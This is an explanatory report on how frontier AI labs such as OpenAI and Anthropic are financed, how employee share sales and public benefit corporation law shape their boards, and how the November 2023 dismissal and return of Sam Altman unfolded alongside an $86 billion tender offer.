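# Mission and money at frontier AI labs: employee share sales, outside investors and the board's power to say no

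## How frontier labs are financed, what their employees own and whom their boards serve

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, began by promising to put the benefit of humanity ahead of profit. Each has a mission, meaning a written public purpose. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its declared mission is still that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do) should benefit everyone. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic as a for-profit company with a mission written into its certificate of incorporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, that mission is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

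Both companies also depend on outside investors and pay their staff largely in shares. Investors and employees therefore gain or lose with the company's value, while the directors answer, wholly or in part, for the mission. These interests rarely conflict, because revenue pays for research, including safety research. They can conflict when a board considers a step that may serve the mission but will cost money, such as holding back a model or dismissing a popular chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, while staff were waiting to sell part of their stakes. A mission override is a decision in which directors knowingly put the company's finances at serious risk for the sake of safety or the mission. Whether a board can carry one through depends a good deal on who owns the company, how the owners turn their shares into cash, and what the law requires of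 directors.

### Why a lab with a mission needs outside capital

A lab has to pay for the chips that train a model long before the model earns anything. In March 2019, OpenAI explained that the most striking AI systems also used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) recount in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the nonprofit's board judged gifts and grants insufficient for its purpose and built a structure that could take private investment.

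The sums have since grown much larger. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that spending, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more. A lab could quickly reduce this larger share by training less, but it would soon fall behind the frontier.

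Anthropic has large cash reserves, but it needs capital mostly to meet future obligations under contracts it has already signed. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. Its amended filing of 2 November listed contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), with another $150 billion to $175 billion possible under arrangements that have no fixed dollar commitment. A Barron's count in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030.

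Anthropic would owe many of these bills even if its business shrank. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Wall Street Journal figures of $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, all payable "regardless of actual usage". Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, so the gap is not a sign of approaching insolvency, but the plan works only if sales keep climbing. If the board held back a product for safety reasons, the company would still have to pay for the chips.

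### Pay in shares, and two ways of selling them

Labs also need researchers, who are scarce. A young company cannot match the salaries of established technology firms from its own cash, but it can offer shares that may become valuable. OpenAI said its financial reasons for creating a for-profit arm in 2019 were to raise capital and to attract employees with "startup-like equity".

Shares also encourage employees to stay, because the shares promised at hiring vest, or become theirs, gradually. Vesting commonly takes four years at American start-ups, and anyone who leaves early forfeits their unvested shares. Over time, the staff's combined stake can become large. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit held 26% of the new company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

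Until a company lists on a stock exchange, this wealth exists mainly on paper. The shares have no publicly quoted price and nobody is free to buy them, so employees lack liquidity, the ability to turn shares into cash.

In a primary sale, a company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. In a secondary sale, an existing holder sells shares and keeps the proceeds. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) of November 2026 included both. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the company sold 956.35 million shares and existing holders sold 23.65 million, all at $83. Before fees, Anthropic received about $79.4 billion and the existing holders just under $2 billion.

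The distinction between primary and secondary sales matters when someone argues that a board has endangered the company by upsetting a share sale. If a primary sale falls through, the company has less money for its computing bills, whereas if a secondary sale does, the company's cash is unchanged and the employees bear the loss. A failed secondary sale may still hurt the company later, because disappointed staff can leave and the collapse worries the next round of investors.

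### How a tender offer works

Private companies usually organise secondary sales for their staff as tender offers, which are offers to buy shares from existing holders at a fixed price within a fixed period.

An employee share sale begins with a decision by the company, because shares in a private company normally carry transfer restrictions. The holder may need the company's consent to sell, or may have to let the company match any outside bid. An employee who finds a buyer independently may therefore be unable to sell if the company refuses. In practice, management and the board decide whether a sale takes place, when, and who may take part.

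Employees can sell their stakes to outside investors, as OpenAI's staff did in a sale completed in early 2023. The staff did not then own ordinary shares, so the investors bought "profit units", which The Information, a technology news site, describes as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. A company can also buy the stakes itself, using its own cash. Anthropic did this in 2025, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

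The parties then settle on a price, either by using the one from the latest funding round or by negotiating. Anthropic paid its staff for their shares at the $61.5 billion valuation that investors had accepted that March. The Information reports that OpenAI's investors negotiated for months before agreeing to a price that implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion. Dividing the valuation by the number of shares, including those promised but not yet issued, gives a rough price per share. Buyers want a low price and sellers want a high one, while management has mixed motives, since a high price pleases the staff but also raises the valuation that the next funding round will have to beat.

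In Anthropic's 2025 offer, current and former staff with at least two years at the company could each sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. Such caps ration the limited money available to buy shares. They also leave employees with most of their shares, and so with most of their financial incentive to stay and to want the company to grow.

Once the documents go out, American securities rules give holders at least 20 business days to accept. Each employee states how many shares to sell, and if the total exceeds what the buyers will pay for, the organisers commonly reduce everyone's sale in proportion. After the deadline, the company records the transfers and the sellers receive their money, less tax. Buyers can usually withdraw if the company's position changes materially before then. So for some weeks, or often months counting the negotiations, hundreds of people may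 be expecting money that a single bad event could take away.

A hypothetical engineer at a frontier lab has 200,000 shares, of which 150,000 have vested. At $100 a share, her vested shares are worth $15 million and her unvested shares $5 million. The company announces a tender offer in which each person may sell up to 20% of their vested shares, with a cap of $2 million. Twenty per cent of hers would be 30,000 shares, worth $3 million, so the cap limits her to selling 20,000. She then has $2 million in cash before tax and $18 million still in company shares. If she resigned at that point, she would lose the $5 million in unvested shares.

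Now let the company's valuation, and with it the share price, fall by half, either after the sale or before it.

| Situation | Cash | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer, at $100 | $0 | $15.0m | $5.0m | $20.0m |
| After the sale, at $100 | $2.0m | $13.0m | $5.0m | $20.0m |
| Price halves after the sale | $2.0m | $6.5m | $2.5m | $11.0m |
| Price halves first, sale goes ahead at $50 | $1.5m | $6.0m | $2.5m | $10.0m |
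| Price halves first, buyers withdraw | $0 | $7.5m | $2.5m | $10.0m |

The sale only reduces her paper loss from the fall in the company's value from $10 million to $9 million, but the cash probably matters more to her. If the bad news arrives after closing, she has $2 million in the bank whatever happens to the company. If it arrives before closing and the buyers withdraw, she has no cash from her shares and no promise of another offer. Her reason to oppose anything that might disturb the company is therefore strongest just before a sale closes.

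It is harder to say how a completed sale affects her attitude. Nine-tenths of her wealth still depends on the company's value, so she has nearly the same financial interest in its growth as before. But with $2 million in cash, she can afford to resign or speak up against management, which she could not if all her wealth were in shares. Staff sales may therefore reduce the influence of money on employees as well as increase it.

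A stock market listing eventually lets shareholders sell on any trading day instead of waiting for an occasional tender offer. Existing holders normally first accept a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a set time after the listing so that insiders don't flood the market with shares. Secondary sales can also affect the company's own funding. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that heavy sales, or even the expectation of them, could depress the share price and make it harder for the company to raise equity later.

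Lock-ups can end in stages. Anthropic let employees sell 10% of their shares at the start of trading and, Mint reports, another 35% after its first quarterly results, with later sales only under plans fixed well in advance. The seven founders may not sell most of their stock for 365 days. The shares fell in early trading on the morning after the listing, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) attributed the fall to fear of insider selling. Asian and American markets were falling at the same time, so it is uncertain how much the lock-up terms contributed.

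### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI first tried to raise money from investors without giving them control by creating what it called a "capped-profit" company. In 2019 the nonprofit set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, and moved most of its staff there. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a right to a share of profits but no control. The general partner, an entity wholly owned by the nonprofit, controlled the partnership. OpenAI later added a second company below the partnership, which the nonprofit's entity also managed and in which Microsoft took a minority stake. Aprill and colleagues describe the arrangement as "belt and suspenders" because at each level, the people who had put in money or labour had agreed in writing that the nonprofit's board was in charge.

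OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each partner on how much that partner could take out. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds and claimed that, if it succeeded, it would bring in orders of magnitude more than it would owe to investors and staff.

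A hundredfold return is rare even among successful start-ups, so the cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. Until their returns reached the cap, investors gained from each extra dollar of value just as shareholders in an ordinary company do. The cap determined who would own the surplus if AGI made OpenAI extremely rich, but it did little to change what investors and employees wanted in the years before that.

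In those years the design relied on control and warnings. Investors and employees signed documents that opened with a large purple box, where they accepted that the mission came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, has reproduced the clause. Investors also read that the company might never make a profit and that they could lose everything. The agreement added that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

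OpenAI allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests and the mission might conflict, expressly including decisions on payouts to investors and employees.

Legally, then, the board was about as free as it could be to disappoint its investors. In practice its position was weaker, because employees and investors who sign a warning lose their grounds for complaint but still want the money, and they can still resign, lobby or withhold the next investment. Aprill and colleagues observed that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless directors do their duty, and they suspected that a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion made it hard for staff and investors to focus on purposes written down years earlier.

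OpenAI removed the caps on returns in its 2025 restructuring. Its for-profit arm is now OpenAI Group PBC, and all its owners, including the nonprofit, hold conventional stock with no limit on gains.

### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation's directors

Both labs are now Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit.

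Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, by contrast, must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. The rule is strictest when control of the company is for sale, because the *Revlon* decision of 1986 then requires directors to get the best price reasonably available. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even directors who thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer. A PBC's board could have taken its doubts about him into account.

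The statute does not weight the three interests or set a minimum for any of them. Section 365(b) protects a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any reasoned decision passes that test. A board could lawfully favour safety at great cost one year and revenue the next.

No court had tested these provisions directly for thirteen years. The first written decision came on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a dispute over a PBC called MPower Financing. The company was running out of cash and close to breaching its debt terms. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. The court held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the highest price does not apply to a PBC (Greco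 and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). It dismissed the case under section 365(b) but left open whether some future sale of a PBC might call for closer scrutiny.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a PBC board which is disinterested, informed and has a rational purpose should enjoy "significant protection and flexibility". That seems right, though the case was an easy test because MPower's directors were trying to keep the company solvent and the plaintiffs never challenged how the directors had weighed the public benefit. A board that knowingly gave up billions for safety would rely on the same statutory language but face much angrier stockholders.

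Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. OpenAI's 2019 rule was far stricter, since it took the vote away from directors with a stake. Section 365(c) also protects directors who have no conflict of interest but fail to balance properly. Their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of liability and indemnity, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, so they run little personal financial risk.

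In any case, hardly anyone can sue directors over their balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, and under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. At the valuation implied by OpenAI's restructuring, about $500 billion, 2% came to some $10 billion of stock. For a listed company, the threshold falls to $2 million of stock if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price this is about 24,100 shares, which a single long-serving employee could own. Listing therefore lets far more stockholders sue, but most who do will presumably want directors to give more weight to their financial interests. Members of the public have no standing to sue and may not even see the progress report that section 366 requires at least every two years, because the company owes it only to stockholders unless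 its certificate or bylaws require publication.

### How a nonprofit board's duties differ

A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes, and have no stockholders' interests to balance. The organisation's assets must stay devoted to charity even if the board changes those purposes or dissolves it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes OpenAI's original form as carrying a "legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors".

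A nonprofit director can still have excellent reasons to protect the operating company's finances, because a charity whose company goes bankrupt will struggle to advance its purpose. But the nonprofit director has to justify a profitable decision as a means to the mission, while a PBC director may value the stockholders' gain for its own sake and trade some of the mission for it.

Enforcement is weaker than the campaigners' phrase suggests. Aprill and colleagues name the Delaware attorney general as the main official with power to act, with a possible role for California's. They were unsure whether anyone else, apart from present or former directors, could bring a claim. They found that Delaware is "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and that the regulators are short of funds. The federal tax authority is generally satisfied if a charity serves some valid charitable purpose, even if it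 isn't the original one. Nonprofit directors have the firmer duty to the public, but enforcing it falls mainly to a state attorney general.

OpenAI now has both a nonprofit board and a public benefit corporation (PBC) board. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so nearly all of them had a duty to the charity as well as a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the restructuring terms add an exception to ordinary PBC law, under which the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The effect of this exception depends largely on whether the board treats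 a given choice, such as the release date of a new model, as a safety decision or a commercial one. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent and relies instead on a trust that elects a majority of its directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

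## The dismissal of Sam Altman and the $86 billion share sale, November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI still had its capped-profit structure, and the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman. Late the following Tuesday they agreed to take him back, and all of them except D'Angelo gave up their seats.

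When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's staff were weeks away from selling a large block of their stakes to outside investors. The sale gave them a strong financial reason to want him back, and a popular explanation is that they forced his return to save it. People who were there have also given other reasons, some under oath, and most of those would have applied even if no sale had been planned.

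### Why the board dismissed Altman

That Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board no longer had confidence in Altman. The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in their duties. They gave no other public reason and no examples. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to the announcement, so they had nothing to gain or lose from the coming share sale, but Sutskever did have a stake.

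Sutskever had also prepared much of the case against Altman, in a 52-page memo written at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the directors' discussions. In October 2025 he testified about this in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He linked the timing to the departure of several directors, who had left in quick succession for various reasons, and did not mention the share sale.

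Toner gave examples of Altman's conduct in an interview for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. In October 2023 two executives told the directors about their own experiences with Altman, using the phrase "psychological abuse", and gave them screenshots.

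Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, publicly rejected Toner's account and described ChatGPT as a research project on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has maintained that Altman held the fund only for convenience and had no personal financial interest in it. There may also have been personal grievances. In October Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* cites people with knowledge of the matter who said Sutskever took this as a slight and spoke of quitting. Sutskever's lawyer denied that he had threatened to quit.

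The reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that OpenAI released only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

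Taylor and Summers oversaw this review, and they owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, so the findings deserve some caution. But Toner agrees with them on the main point. After leaving the board, she wrote in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors did not want to slow its work. Safety still mattered indirectly, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot tell whether his safety checks work. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, McCauley testified that she had expected the stakes for AI safety "to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

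WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. They did not knowingly put the company at risk, so the decision was not a mission override. They came closer to one over the following weekend, when they resisted Altman's return after his colleagues had warned them that the company might collapse.

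### Five days in November

On Friday the board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but planned to keep him in his job at the company. He resigned within hours. Three more people resigned that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built its technology into many products, appeared to have had no warning, according to Fortune (2023).

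Altman's side began to organise almost at once. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard second-hand reports of calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees, "There's been an evil coup." *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of later reporting, describes what Altman called a "government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, where a crisis-communications manager urged an aggressive social media campaign.

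Over the weekend the board also lost the support of Murati, whom it had just promoted. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. In recorded testimony that the court played in May 2026, she said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she wanted him to stay, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her as saying, "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

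Murati also exchanged texts with Altman, who asked whether matters were moving "directionally good or bad". She replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to trial evidence described in Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* credits Murati with championing Altman's and Brockman's reinstatement while she was interim chief executive. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

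On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman to lead an AI group of its own. That day and the next, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board demanding that the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They warned that they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Sutskever also signed. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

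The directors gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. The board now consisted of Summers, D'Angelo and Taylor, its chair. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for having been "ready to welcome all of us" and said that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. The researchers who had resigned on Friday also came back.

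### What happened to the share sale

When Altman was dismissed, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that Saturday, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that the sale was in its final stages and could close as soon as the next month. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. Because this was a secondary sale, the money would go to those sellers and not to OpenAI.

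The $86 billion valuation was nearly three times the previous one, which GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* gives as $29 billion in April 2023, after Microsoft had invested $10 billion. Staff could therefore hope to sell at a price that made a $1 million stake from April worth nearly $3 million. If buyers had spent exactly $1 billion and the money had been split equally among 770 employees, each would have received about $1.3 million. This figure is only a rough guide to what people expected, because former employees and investors could sell too and staff did not all hold equal stakes.

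The dismissal put those expectations in doubt within a day. By Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to be cancelled or to go ahead only at a lower valuation, according to an extract from The Information in The Loadstar. They had no jobs at OpenAI to protect, so their view that Altman's removal had made their stakes harder to sell is useful evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) spread the news more widely on Sunday, so employees could easily have known of the risk to the sale before they signed the letter.

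Less is known about what the buyers told OpenAI during those days. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* states that Thrive put its planned investment on hold and signalled that it would proceed only if Altman returned. If that is right, employees had more to worry about than OpenAI's value in general, because a particular investor would buy their shares only if the board reversed its decision. But the account is second-hand, and it is unclear how many employees knew of any such condition. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million before the dismissal, and The Information could not establish whether it still intended to take part.

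The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. The Information reported that the valuation was still $86 billion, and a source expected the sale to close in December, but holders had until early January 2024 to accept the offer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans Share Sale Following Leadership Turmoil*, relaying the Financial Times, called the sale a possible test of how much the turmoil had hurt OpenAI.

The unchanged price suggests that buyers cared more about who ran OpenAI than about the governance weaknesses that the week had exposed. Alternatively, demand for the shares may already have been well above $1 billion, so buyers who were scared off were easy to replace.

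### Did the sale drive the staff's letter?

The timing is consistent with this, since the directors removed Altman just before employees expected to be paid for their shares, when they would have worried most about the sale failing.

Toner, who sat on the board throughout, also named the sale when asked in 2024 why staff had rallied to Altman. She said that some were "about to make a lot of money from this upcoming tender offer", but she also mentioned people's love for their team, their fear of losing their jobs and their attachment to the work. She thought all of these motives took effect because others had presented staff with only two options: either Altman came back at once with a board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She did not say which motive was strongest. She was one of the directors whom the letter told to resign, so she had some reason to emphasise unflattering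 motives.

Employees had a financial interest in OpenAI beyond the share sale. A lasting collapse in the company's value would have hurt the stakes they planned to keep as well as those they hoped to sell, and this would have been true in any month of 2023. So even if money was the main motive, the sale itself may not have been, and it mainly added urgency.

An employee who expected the board to yield could have signed the threat to move to Microsoft as a way to protect the share sale. If the staff had carried out the threat, OpenAI would have been worth very little and nobody would have bought their shares at an $86 billion valuation, but the employee would still have had a job at Microsoft. Employees had little to lose by signing either way, so a signature is poor evidence of any particular motive.

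The resignations on the first evening fit the financial explanation less well. Brockman and the researchers who followed him quit before The Information reported that the sale was in danger, and people who leave a company normally give up their unvested stakes. They may have expected to do well in a new venture with Altman, but personal loyalty, or anger at how the board had treated Altman and Brockman, explains why they quit more easily than a wish to complete the sale.

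Of the possible motives for signing the employees' letter, fear of collapse has the best support in sworn testimony. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety. In testimony that SarkariForms reproduces, she said she understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and she criticized OpenAI in the rest of her testimony, so she had little reason to flatter her fellow signatories. But as a safety researcher, she was hardly typical of the staff.

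Sutskever's reversal supports the same explanation. He had proposed Altman's removal and then signed a letter calling for his return, and he testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His stake was large. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* put it at about $7 billion in May 2026, when OpenAI was worth some $850 billion. Witnesses also tend to remember their motives favorably, but Sutskever would not have proposed the removal if his main concern had been protecting his stake.

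Many employees may have signed because the board never gave them an adequate explanation. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but not about what. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reconstructed the affair for a book from dozens of interviews with insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, attributes the outcome largely to the directors' failure to persuade executives and employees that Altman had to go.

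Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected the staff to cheer. Under oath, Sutskever said instead that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He misjudged the staff even though he worked with them every day, which helps to explain why the board had so little ready to tell them.

A fuller explanation might have won over some employees, but probably not all. Murati knew the complaints about Altman better than almost anyone, since many were hers, and she still wanted him back. The prospect of losing the company mattered more to her than what she knew about him.

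Pressure from colleagues must also have influenced some of those who signed. Once most of a team has signed a letter, anyone who holds out has to explain why, and may soon be working for the person whose return they did not support. Toner said that some employees had experienced retaliation from Altman and were afraid to oppose him. She did not name them, and their number is unknown. If her claim is true, some of the people who signed would have preferred that he stay away.

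Immigration rules could have mattered to some of the staff. Foreigners on an H-1B visa, a common US permit for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The collapse of OpenAI would have frightened them whatever its shares were worth, and an offer from a large sponsor such as Microsoft would have been a relief. Neither Toner nor Campbell mentioned this plausible motive when explaining the letter.

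The public evidence is not enough to separate or rank these motives, because they all gave employees reason to sign. An employee who feared the company's collapse feared for colleagues, salary, visa and equity at once. Nearly everyone signed, so there are too few refusals for a useful comparison. It would help to know whether recent recruits with nothing to sell were slower to sign than people with large vested stakes, but no such figures are public. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the sale made employees more anxious and less patient, and that a large majority would probably have wanted Altman back even without the sale.

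### Toner's remark about destroying the company

During the crisis, Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The staff quoted the remark against the board in their letter, and it became widely known. Later versions were harsher. Futurism, paraphrasing a New York Times report, wrote that she had said destroying OpenAI would serve the mission better than Altman's return as chief executive.

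Sutskever testified that the executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and by his recollection she said so even more bluntly. She was rejecting the argument that the board had to give in, not announcing a plan to destroy the company.

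An OpenAI lawyer warned the directors that they could be in breach of their fiduciary duties to investors if the company fell apart, according to *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama*, which draws on Toner's interview with the Wall Street Journal. She replied that the nonprofit's mission came first. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports that she was responding to what she considered "intimidation tactics" by the lawyer.

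The lawyer's argument, as she reported it, was weak. OpenAI's investors had accepted in writing that the mission took priority over their returns, and the directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purpose. A stronger argument would have been that the company was by far the charity's most valuable asset, so directors who lost it through carelessness would be failing the charity itself.

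Toner was right in principle that destroying the company could fit the mission. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, the mission could also succeed if OpenAI's work helped others build safe AGI. Sutskever conceded that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would fit the mission, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me," he testified. They disagreed about what would happen if OpenAI collapsed. Its researchers would not stop building AI, and most would probably continue at Microsoft under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them.

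Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. A merger might have placed OpenAI's technology with another lab that had its own mission, but it could not have forced OpenAI's employees to join that lab, and they were already threatening to leave.

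### Why the board's legal authority was not enough

McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018, she believed OpenAI's structure was built to withstand investor pressure. In one sense it was, since no investor had a vote on Altman's dismissal and WilmerHale confirmed that the board had the power to dismiss him. But that power covered only official positions and legal entities, while OpenAI's value lay mostly in a few hundred people who could resign and in computing power and capital that came from elsewhere.

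Microsoft's offer was decisive because it gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together. Without it, hundreds of employees would have had to find jobs separately, or wait while Altman raised money for a new company and secured chips to train its models. Some would have hesitated, and the board could have hoped to keep them. Microsoft could employ everyone at once and already supplied OpenAI's computing power. It did not need a board seat to influence the outcome, because it could offer the staff a credible way to continue their work without the board.

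The board could not easily have replaced Microsoft as a supplier of computing power. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pressed Campbell on the vast amount AI development requires. She accepted that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A nonprofit that only studied AI safety or advised governments could manage with far less, but OpenAI had chosen to pursue its mission by building frontier models, and the directors had no plan for a smaller organisation.

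The dismissal put OpenAI's next funding round at risk, because investors who had just watched the board remove a chief executive without warning would have hesitated to invest more.

The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without notifying key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people the directors might speak to, but he knew of no attempt to contact them. He had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

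Toner says secrecy was unavoidable because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board before it could vote if he had learned of the plan. That explains why the directors told almost nobody beforehand, but not why they were so poorly prepared afterwards. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a blog post, makes this criticism. The directors' discussions had gone on for weeks without a leak, and they could have used that time to draft a clear public explanation, ask the complaining executives for statements on the record, and make sure that Murati would defend the decision before they gave her Altman's job.

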